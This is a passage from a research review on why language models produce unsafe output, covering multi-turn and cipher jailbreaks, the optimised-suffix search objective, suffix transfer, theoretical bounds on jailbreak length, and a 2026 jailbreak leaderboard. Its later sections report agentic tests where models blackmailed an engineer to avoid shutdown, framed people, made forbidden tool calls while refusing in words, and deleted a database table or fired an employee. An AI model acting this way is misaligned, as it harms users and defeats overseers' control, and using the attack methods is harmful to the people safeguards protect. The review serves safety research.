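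The conversations succeeded for 84.5% of requests on GPT-4o, 78.5% on both GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 79% and 85.5% on two Llama 3 models, and 60% on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The average was 77.7%. The judge does not seem to have inflated these rates much. It rated 82% of a sample of attacks on GPT-4o as successful, compared with 88% by the majority vote of ten people. For Claude, the judge's figure was 74% and the human figure was 70%.

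Ren and colleagues also tried older attacks on the same requests. Translating the requests into other languages worked only on GPT-3.5, and ciphers worked at most 10% of the time on the other five models. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of unsafe answers, ciphers should work more often than conversations in English. The comparison isn't clean, because developers may have trained newer models on ciphers and translations, some models may have misread them, and the conversations allowed more attempts. Still, unsafe answers did not closely track how strange the input looked.

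Ren and colleagues call this a "natural distribution shift", since the questions resemble ordinary text and use no role play or invented scenario. The term is generous, because the model that planned each conversation knew the harmful goal and, when the target refused a question, rewrote it to avoid the sensitive words. Leaving out this rewriting lowered the average success rate on five models from 81.2% to 72.7%, so most of the successes did not need it. The conversations are still adversarial inputs, even if a curious user could have asked most of the questions. In one published example, the last question is openly about how to exploit legal loopholes that the earlier questions brought up.

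In another example, o1-preview identifies the harmful intent in its written reasoning and then works out an answer anyway. Failure to recognise an unfamiliar kind of request cannot explain this case. Competing objectives might explain it, but one example is weak evidence.

### The same meaning in a different structure

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, define the failure using pairs of inputs that have the same meaning and are equally harmful but differ in structure, such as one message and the same text split over several messages. A model is safe for a pair if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to the other. Their definition does not mention distance from training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) similarly calls jailbreaking "a failure of invariance".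 This view is easier to test than a claim about unfamiliarity because researchers can choose the pairs before they see any responses, but it does not explain why the failure happens.

Broomfield and colleagues call this "a key failure mechanism" and argue that research should concentrate on it. Many known attacks fit the definition, including ciphers, translation and split messages. These attacks are easier to study than gibberish found by a computer search, because people can understand them and they often work on several models and for many goals. Solving the problem would remove a large group of jailbreaks at once, and a model that fails at it cannot be robust in general. These are good reasons to work on the problem, but they do not show that it causes most unsafe output. The definition excludes attacks based on competing objectives because they can change a request's meaning, and would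 exclude many of the questions in the two studies above for the same reason.

In these experiments, the structure of an attack affected how often it succeeded, but not in a consistent direction. Across eight models, splitting a text attack over several turns raised the average success rate only from 21.0% to 24.1%. Using several images instead of one raised it from 16.4% to 28.4%. On GPT-4o, harmful text succeeded 10% of the time when typed and 37% of the time when spread over several images, but on GPT-4o mini the rate fell from 9% to 2%. When the attack asked for a reply in Welsh, an early version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers 58% of the time if the attack came in one turn and 4% if it was split over several.

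Averages can hide differences between individual prompts. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only in a single turn. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but chance alone would not produce such a large imbalance towards multi-turn attacks. Most of the inputs used ciphers, pictures of text or requests for replies in rare languages, so the results are better evidence about unfamiliar forms of input than about rewording.

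Broomfield and colleagues tested a defence that comes close to an experiment on why image attacks succeed. GPT-4o first rewrote each image attack as a plain English instruction, and the system refused the original input if GPT-4o refused the rewritten version. Unsafe answers fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose only from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o could evidently recognise most of these requests as harmful once they were in a familiar form. Ren and colleagues tried a rephrasing defence on their conversations, which were already in plain English. It lowered the success rate on GPT-4o only from 84.5% to 80%, though it helped more on two weaker models. The two defences differ in detail, but the contrast suggests that unfamiliar form explains the success of the image attacks much better than that of the conversations.

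### Is it still the same request?

A model that refuses a request but answers a rewording of it has failed only if it should have refused the rewording too. Small changes in a request can determine whether the model should refuse it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy or persuasion. A model that answers the first and refuses the second is behaving as intended.

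Addepalli and colleagues checked that the new questions kept the original meaning by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They report no human check that the new questions were as harmful as the originals. Two questions can have similar embeddings because they share a subject, even if they ask for different things. Some of the successful questions they published look legitimate. One asks how criminals use infected computers for surveillance, which a security textbook would explain. In the talk, Addepalli gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to write an email that tricks people out of their bank details, but answers a question about the steps such a fraud commonly involves. Someone trying to avoid being cheated might well ask the second question.

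The results for weaker models also suggest that many of the related questions were milder than the originals. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 35% of the original requests and 36% of the paraphrases, but to only 9.5% of the related questions. If the related questions had been requests for the same thing, it should have answered them unsafely about as often. GPT-3.5 similarly gave unsafe answers to 26% of the paraphrases and 12% of the related questions.

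Plain paraphrases are therefore better evidence than related questions, although they worked less often on GPT-4o. Even a paraphrase can change what is being asked, as when one turned an instruction to develop malware into a question about whether such malware is possible.

The judge can correct for some of this. Addepalli and colleagues showed it the reworded question and the reply, and told it to mark the reply safe if the question was harmless. They did not show it the original request, so it could not check whether the reply served the original purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a stricter method. The judge compares the reply with the original harmful request, so a rewrite that removes the harm does not count as a successful attack. Ren and colleagues also judged replies against the original request. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language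 Models* (2026) goes further and counts an attack as successful only if the answer is relevant to the harmful intent, factually correct and complete enough to use. This is a sensible test of danger, but a model that gives a wrong answer to a harmful request has still failed to refuse it.

Models are also inconsistent about harmless requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built 10,000 prompts in groups of close paraphrases to study cases where a model accepts one wording of a harmless request and refuses another. Such errors suggest that wording influences refusal, whatever the user's intent.

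### Does calling these inputs OOD explain anything?

Ordinary rewordings are arguably still OOD for safety training, even though they are normal English. A model might learn to refuse the phrasings in its safety data without learning what makes them harmful, and a new phrasing would then fall outside what it had learned. Ren and colleagues point out that existing safety datasets consist mainly of single questions and answers, so five-turn conversations could easily be missing.

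The objection is that a definition this broad explains nothing. If a short English question counts as OOD because the model answered it, then every failure is OOD and no experiment could count against the explanation. Addepalli and colleagues come close to using such a definition. They call their prompts "in-distribution", meaning that they resemble natural text, but also attribute the prompts' success to small shifts away from the safety training data, which they had not seen for GPT-4o. They infer from the newer models' refusals of the JailbreakBench requests that these models may have been trained on them. This reasoning is circular in the same way as Wei and colleagues' guess that safety training never mentioned a particular encyclopaedia website.

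Broomfield and colleagues found that a Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual visual forms, and they suggest it was treating OOD inputs as potentially harmful. Unfamiliarity may well cause both too much refusal and too little, but an explanation that allows for both has to specify beforehand which to expect.

The OOD explanation would be testable with an independent measure of how far a prompt lies from a model's safety data. Researchers would need a model whose safety data they could inspect, and would have to calculate each test prompt's distance before seeing any answers. They could then check whether more distant prompts get more unsafe answers, among requests that people judge equally harmful and the model understands equally well. Distance should also predict failures better than simpler measures, such as a prompt's length or how many alarming words it contains.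 Perplexity is unsuitable because it measures how unusual a text is in general, and by a similar measure the related questions were nearly as normal as the originals. Distances between a model's activations are one candidate.

Addepalli and colleagues ran something close to such a test. On GPT-3.5, the success rate fell as they required the questions to be more similar to the original request, though it was still about 80% at a similarity of 0.7 out of 1. But they measured similarity to the original request, which may not be in the safety data at all. A stricter requirement also leaves fewer questions to try, which lowers the chance that at least one works even if every question is equally effective.

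Distance from the training data cannot be the whole explanation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different collections of text, with three separate runs for each collection. They gave every model the same safety training and tested it on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, with 20 answers to each. They measured how closely the prompts that got past refusal matched between pairs of models, using a correlation in which 1 means a perfect match. Pairs from the same pretraining run scored 0.984, even when their safety examples came in a different order. Pairs from separate runs on the same text scored 0.811, and pairs pretrained on different text scored 0.779.

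If two models trained on the same data, any prompt is equally far from that data for both, so distance cannot explain why a prompt makes one fail and not the other. Something that varied between the training runs, such as the random starting values or the order of the text, must have made the difference. A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and distance could explain much of what the models have in common. The choice of pretraining text also accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed. The experiment tested billion-parameter models with deliberate jailbreaks, and nobody has repeated it with ordinary rewordings on a leading commercial model.

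## Are inputs found by optimisation a separate cause?

Chang and colleagues' experiment suggests that each language model has its own weak points, which its training data do not fully determine. An attacker with a copy of the model can look for them by running an automated search for the text that makes an unsafe reply most likely. The result is often gibberish, so it is OOD for safety training as well as adversarial. The OOD explanation covers optimised inputs if they work because they are gibberish, but they need a different explanation if they work because a search picked them out of countless alternatives.

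### From altered images to automated suffixes

The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker looks for a change to the pixels that makes a wrong label as likely as possible. Su, Kempe and Ullrich explain in *Mission Impossible* (2024) that the attacker usually limits the size of the change so that a person would not notice it. The classifier can therefore mislabel an image that looks ordinary.

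Text allows no invisible changes, because a reader can see every added word. Attacks on language models usually leave the request alone and add a suffix to it. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, trace the method to a 2019 search by Wallace and colleagues, which Zou and colleagues adapted in 2023 to attack safety-trained chat models. Take a set of harmful requests x₁, x₂ and so on, and for each one an agreeable opening yᵢ that the attacker would like the reply to have. The search looks for the single suffix s that maximises

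the sum over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ followed by s)

where P is the probability the model gives to that opening. The 2023 search uses the model's internal gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the model.

The objective rewards only the agreeable opening, so optimised suffixes seem to exploit the same conflict as Wei and colleagues' forced openings. They may also exploit something else. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), optimised suffixes raised the success rate even when the researchers had already written the agreeable opening into the model's reply, and they helped more than a meaningless string of exclamation marks did.

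### Strange or selected?

A model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has more than 10⁸⁹ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. If only one in 10⁵⁰ of them defeated safety training, there would still be more than 10³⁹ such suffixes, but nobody would find one by typing at random. A search can therefore expose a worst-case risk that ordinary testing would miss.

Selected text works much better than unselected text, which should not happen if strangeness caused the failures. *LARGO* (2025) reports success rates of 42% to 79% for text from optimised starting points, and 2% to 5.5% for text from random ones. The optimised text was also less surprising, as measured by perplexity.

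Optimised suffixes also vary a lot in how many requests they work on. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes* examines over 1,000 of them on Gemma 2, each optimised for one harmful request. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. All came from the same kind of search, so strangeness alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for every request in JailbreakBench. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success. When the statistical model also accounted for differences among requests and among suffixes, it explained 61%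 to 79%. So some requests are easier to jailbreak and some suffixes are stronger, for reasons that have little to do with subject matter.

Optimised inputs can also be fluent text. Su and colleagues ran several automated attacks on an open model before its preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. Plain HarmBench requests succeeded 32% of the time. The gibberish suffixes of 2023 succeeded on 59% of the requests, an attack that evolves fluent text on 57%, and one in which another language model writes the prompts on 65%.

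An attacker's inputs succeed much more often than other inputs that look equally odd because optimisation selects the ones that work. But the model would fail on the same input if somebody typed it by accident, so optimisation is better described as a way of finding failures than as a cause of them.

### Do optimised suffixes transfer between models?

Gibberish is probably rare in every model's safety training, so if suffixes worked because they were unfamiliar, a suffix found on one model should usually work on others. The 2023 study reported that its suffixes transferred to other models, even commercial ones, and many researchers came to regard transfer as reliable.

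Meade and colleagues tested this on 13 open models with 25 varied harmful requests. They measured how many percentage points a suffix added to the attack success rate. Six models had received preference training for safety. The other seven had learned to refuse, if at all, only through fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

Suffixes optimised on the groups of models that had worked best in 2023 transferred to some of the fine-tuned models but added almost nothing on the six preference-trained ones. Suffixes did not reliably transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Those optimised directly on the larger version for up to 24 hours added only 4 points on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 results on the open models that both studies used, so they attribute the disagreement to their wider choice of models.

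Poor transfer between models is evidence against strangeness as the main cause, since the same gibberish should be unfamiliar to all of them. Transfer also depends on direction. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5, which is easier to jailbreak, than suffixes from Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

Three of the fine-tuned models that Meade and colleagues examined more closely refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models did. But after 100 steps of the search, suffixes added at least 40 points on the fine-tuned models in this comparison and nothing on two preference-trained ones. The suffixes also worked on subjects that the search had not used, such as hate speech. A model's refusal rate on ordinary tests was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would resist a search.

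The models also differed in size, data and the amount of human red-teaming, so these results don't establish that preference training makes models robust. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset by each method, and both versions were about equally easy to attack. The researchers suspect that the model or the dataset was too small. Kumar and colleagues found that the labels in this dataset, HH-RLHF, often record helpfulness instead of safety, so neither version may have learned much about refusing.

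Su and colleagues' results suggest that preference training gives some protection against gibberish suffixes. It lowered their success rate from 80% to 47% on 100 requests from one test set, but only from 59% to 53% on HarmBench.

### The mixture argument

Some researchers argue that a determined attacker will always find a way through. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

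P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the unsafe component before the model has read any prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then acts as evidence about which component is writing, and by Bayes' rule

odds of the unsafe component after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose each token of a well-chosen prompt gives β units of evidence for the unsafe component, multiplying its odds by e^β. The odds become even after about (1/β) × ln(1/α) tokens. If α is one in a million and β is 0.5, this takes 13.8/0.5, or about 28 tokens.

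| Tokens in the prompt | 0 | 10 | 20 | 28 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the unsafe component | 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 55% | 98% | 99.8% |

The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Training that made the unsafe component a thousand times rarer would raise the length from 28 tokens to about 41. Generating many answers and keeping the safest one helps about as little, because choosing among n answers adds only (ln n)/β to the length, or about nine tokens for 100 answers.

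The theorem itself counts sentences instead of tokens. It gives every sentence a behaviour score from −1 to +1 and assumes that the unsafe component's average score is at most some negative number γ. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of length

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

can then bring the whole model's average below γ + ε. With the α and β of the example and an ε of 0.1, this is about 35 units, because the unsafe component has to take over almost completely. From experiments on Llama models, they estimate β at 5 to 20 per sentence and ln(1/α) at 18 to 30. The example's β is within this range, since 0.5 per token makes 10 for a sentence of 20 tokens, but its α is larger than their estimates.

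In this argument, strangeness alone does not make a prompt effective. If a string is equally improbable under both components, the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) is 1 and the odds do not change. An effective prompt is likely under the unsafe component and unlikely under the safe one. Role play as an immoral character fits this description much better than gibberish does. The argument also resembles the competing-objectives explanation, because a model that continues text fluently has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing.

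### Does the mixture assumption hold?

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so calling a model a mixture assumes very little. The theorem depends on two further conditions. First, each new sentence sampled from the unsafe component must supply at least β units of evidence on average, however long the preceding text. If that amount shrinks as the prompt grows, the attacker may need a much longer prompt. Second, the unsafe component must keep misbehaving after every possible prompt, including an instruction to stop. A model that learned to recover, by refusing even after a page of hostile text, might contain no such component.

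Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express a bad trait, such as disagreeableness, and prompted the original model with the copy's text. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the length the theory predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

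This shows that a chat model can take on the manner of the text it reads, as the theory requires. But the traits were tone and opinion, and it may be much harder to get a model to give instructions for making a weapon than to change those. A general tendency to imitate the prompt would also produce this result, without two fixed components.

Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the chat model. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would help an attacker. In the worked example, if training cut α to one in a billion but doubled β, the required prompt would shrink from 28 tokens to 21.

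The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, so failing to find one doesn't refute it. It also applies only to the model itself, and doesn't show whether the prompt would get past a separate filter that a company might put in front of the model.

### An argument from the number of harmful replies

Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a forbidden subject, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. They assume that safety training makes harmful replies less likely without removing them from the range of possible replies, and that the attacker can shift the model's probabilities over replies by a distance of up to ε. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

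1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a_ε))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity a_ε rises with the attacker's power and with the share of possible replies that are harmful. The quantity γₛ (unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' γ) measures how tightly training concentrates models in the region that is safe even from this attacker. The probability is over the models that training might produce, so it isn't the chance that any one attempt works.

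The result depends heavily on γₛ. In a hypothetical case where a_ε is 5, 1 − Φ(a_ε) is about 0.0000003. If γₛ is a million, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 71%. If it is ten million, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees the attacker no minimum chance of success. Safety training tries to concentrate models in the safe region, but Su and colleagues do not measure how far it succeeds. Their title for the theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", therefore overstates the result.

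Both theories hold that jailbreaks are possible because training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it, not because the inputs are unfamiliar. Su and colleagues blame the part of the training objective that penalises moving away from an earlier version of the model, because that version can still give harmful replies. They changed the penalty so that, for harmful requests, it compared the new model with the earlier model's response to a safer version of the request. The average success rate across attacks fell from 42% to 37% on HarmBench and from 28% to 21% on the other test set. They used the same preference data both times, so the improvement did not come from new examples. The improvement supports the view that conflict within the training objective causes some of the failures, though most of the original success rate remained.

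### How leading systems fared in 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, compares four companies' flagship models. The researchers assembled 67 known jailbreak techniques, including role play, encodings and false claims of authority. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

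| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one, outside biology | $102–206 | $307–581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Plain biology requests blocked before the model replied | 81–83% | 97–100% | 81–100% | 100% |
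| Plain cyber requests blocked | 0% | 0% | 81–94% | 100% |
| Plain chemistry requests blocked | 39% | 0–3% | 0–3% | 100% |

The headline costs were lower than those in the table, at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They are the amount spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found, while the table estimates the cost to an attacker who tries one combination at a time and has to confirm that it works reliably. The two measures can differ widely. For Grok in the cyber domain, FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24, while the second estimate is $206. The figure of over $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, since the testers found no jailbreaks. All the estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

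Repetition explains little of the attacks' success. When the testers sent each plain request ten times, Grok gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 360, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude to none. An attacker hardly needs to search for a jailbreak on Grok, since about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against a live target and adapt to its responses, including the suffix search of 2023. They note that such attacks can be especially effective on the best-defended systems, so their results do not show that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would resist optimised inputs. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (December 2025) that the UK AI Security Institute could jailbreak every leading system it had tested, although the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. A newer index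 from the security company F5 (August 2026) agrees with FAR.AI in placing Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

The comparison also measures whole systems, which include filters as well as models. Claude Fable 5's system blocked every plain harmful request before the model wrote anything, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model itself would resist. Meade and colleagues kept commercial models out of their main analysis partly because they could not know which filters the companies used.

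Filters probably explain some of the differences between domains. All four systems blocked most plain biology requests, and none of the 1,000 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for biology on any of them. Gemini blocked almost nothing in the other four domains, and universal jailbreaks were found in all of them. Grok is a partial exception because it blocked 39% of the chemistry requests, yet chemistry was still its easiest domain to break by the second estimate. The automatic judges also missed about a third of the successful biology attacks when checked against human labels, so biology may look somewhat safer than it is.

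Blocking requests before the model replies cannot be the whole explanation, though. Nearly all plain chemistry requests reached the model with both Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol, yet only Gemini had universal jailbreaks in chemistry. GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned to refuse more robustly, or OpenAI may have caught the harmful replies with a later check on the model's reasoning or output. Finding out which would require running the same attacks with the filters switched off, which only the companies can do for these models.

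## Do models behave unsafely in unfamiliar situations when nobody is attacking?

Attackers choose unusual inputs because those inputs cause failures, so experiments with attacks can't easily separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of hostile design. If unfamiliarity causes failures by itself, models should also behave unsafely when an ordinary task falls outside their safety training.

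### Right in training, wrong elsewhere

Misgeneralisation occurs when a system carries behaviour that was right in training into a situation where it is wrong. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), describes the standard example, a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end a game-playing program collected it in about 95% of attempts. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. It still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, so it had not lost any skill.

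Two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the wall, fitted the training levels equally well, and the program learned the wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, in which a system draws an incorrect general lesson from its training data. The cause is unusually clear because the researchers controlled the training and test levels and knew that the coin's position had changed.

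There is a minor example of goal misgeneralisation in a language model, although Plaut knows of no demonstration outside video games. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which DeepMind's Gopher evaluated expressions and asked the user for the values of any unknowns. Gopher still asked a redundant question when an expression had no unknowns. Nobody was attacking it, but the behaviour wasn't unsafe. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) was the first study to apply the idea to learning from a few examples, without the trial-and-error training used for game-playing systems.

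### Does the argument cover too much?

Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that many safety failures are cases of misgeneralisation. Developers presumably would not release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly after release, the likely reason is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those seen in deployment. For example, systems trained on one hospital's X-rays to detect pneumonia did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

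Plaut doubts that more training can remove the problem, because some new situations are ambiguous. A robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface has no basis for deciding whether it may break a vase in the way. Developers could add vases to the training data, but they can't anticipate everything.

Plaut's argument assumes that the system behaved well in training. Plaut accepts that this can be false, since testers may have missed a rare failure, or developers may have released the system despite a known one. This exception is important for chatbots, because testers can easily miss failures as rare as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking. Plaut also excludes harm from interactions between agents that each behave safely alone.

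Daniel Dewey made a similar argument about distribution shift in *My understanding of the alignment problem*, and a commenter, Richard, objected that it covers too much. He suggested that if a system caused no catastrophes in training, any later catastrophe is a case of distribution shift by definition. Everything in the real world undergoes distribution shift all the time, so the concept rules out very little. Dewey replied that some failures also happen in training without anyone noticing. Plaut allows for these too, so neither argument is true by definition.

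The objection still matters in practice because, as with reworded requests, it is easy to find a difference after a failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a difference between distributions does not by itself show that a system will fail. *Broadening the training set for alignment* adds that dividing situations into in-distribution and OOD is too coarse, because it matters how far and in what ways a situation differs from training. An explanation therefore needs to name the feature that changed and show that it affects the behaviour.

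### From chat to agents

For language models, the best-documented change of this kind is from chatting to acting as an agent, using tools such as email or a database to carry out a task. In 2025, Anthropic published tests that placed models acting as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. Without being asked to, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. They considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, other training had done so, or safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Unlike outsiders, they knew what was in the training data, and the vast majority of the safety data was ordinary chats without tools. The test scenarios also differed in that the model discovers an opportunity to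 misbehave while doing its work, according to another Anthropic study.

To test possible remedies, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on various datasets. They then measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
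| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that discuss the model's ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of chats, without a final rewrite of the replies | – | 19% |

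Adding about 10,000 such scenarios to safety training cut the rate only from 22% to 15%, which suggests that their absence was not the only problem. The advice chats worked far better, even though they contained no tools and the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. They worked only if Claude had first rewritten the replies to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The rewriting changed the quality of the examples but not the kind of situation they covered.

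Safety training had left out this kind of situation, but adding examples of it helped little unless they also taught the model why the behaviour was right. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining and continues the scenario as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

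Kutasov and colleagues also tested the format more directly by adding descriptions of tools to training chats that contained harmful requests, leaving the user's message unchanged. The tools were of no use for the request, but the model's behaviour in the agent scenarios improved faster, by a "small but significant" amount. The researchers made the system prompts more varied and complex at the same time, so the tools may not be the only cause of the faster improvement.

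The blackmail scenarios also contain a conflict that could instead explain the result. The system prompt gives the agent a strong goal that an unethical act would help it achieve. In one published example, the model reasons that using an affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" but puts its instruction to serve American interests first. It evidently recognised the ethical problem, so this looks more like competing objectives than a failure to understand a new situation.

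Every version of the test included the conflict, so the results don't show whether models would misbehave on an equally unfamiliar task without one. The conflict does not inevitably lead to misbehaviour, since the best-trained models almost never misbehaved. Most likely, both the conflict and its unfamiliarity matter, because the conflict gives the model a reason to misbehave and safety training had not taught the model how to handle it.

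These scenarios are also an imperfect test of behaviour without an attacker, because researchers built them to tempt the model and they may look artificial. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* believes that training on similar scenarios made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at noticing when it was being tested, which could account for some of its good behaviour. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after such training, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those it was trained on.

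### Refusing in words but acting with tools

A simpler experiment is to make the same request with and without tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) did this with five open models and 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The tools could, for example, transfer money or change a student's grade. The researchers counted how many of the requests that each model refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call when it was given tools. They also tested a version with jailbreak-style pressure.

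| | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe with tools | Of those, unsafe with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The pressure made little or no difference to three of the five models, so the failures did not depend on hostile wording. Refusal in chat carried over to tool use to some extent. Llama made an unsafe call for 23% of the requests it had refused in chat and for about 48% of those it had not refused (calculated from its overall rate). For Qwen the difference was much smaller, at 52% and about 62%. Command R's rate was low because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

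Gupta and colleagues argue that safety training is overwhelmingly about text, but they infer this from published methods and did not examine these five models' training data. Their prompts with tools also told the model to use particular ones, and a direct instruction to act may compete with refusal. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%. These models could often act safely in the unfamiliar format when reminded, so the format alone does not fully explain their unsafe behaviour.

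Stronger models also sometimes refuse a request in words while making the forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with prompts that named a tool and prompts that only described a goal. All six sometimes did this, and it happened 219 times even with safety instructions in the system prompt. This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, because five of the seven harmful scenarios in each subject area used jailbreak techniques. The study also scored only the model's final message, so some of the refusals may have come after the model had already acted.

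*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause because it changes the training. The researchers trained models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data, and then tested them with a tool on different harmful requests. For three combinations of model and training method, they found evidence that the model had also learned to withhold the tool call. Results for other combinations were inconclusive, and each success comes from a single training run. Text-only safety training can therefore extend to tool use, but not reliably.

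### Harm from harmless requests

Agents can also cause harm when the user doesn't intend any. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes two failures from a catalogue by Microsoft's AI Red Team. In one, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a particular record and it deletes the whole database table. In the other, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee and the agent fires the employee.

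These failures resemble Plaut's vase example, since the agent does what it was built to do when it should have stopped to ask. But the instruction to "get rid of" something is ambiguous even in a familiar setting. *Designing for Doubt* instead attributes the failures to tests that reward agents for going ahead when unsure.

Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved no malicious users, with and without an instruction to quit if they could not rule out bad consequences. The instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. It did not make the tasks more familiar, so a tendency to act rather than quit probably caused some of the failures. Plaut acknowledges that any mention of safety might have had the same effect, even without the option to quit.

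Speakers of low-resource languages may also unintentionally send inputs unlike those in the safety training data. However, Aziz and colleagues, like Marx and Dunaiski, measured unsafe behaviour using deliberately harmful requests, so their results do not show how often ordinary speakers get unsafe answers.

### Long conversations

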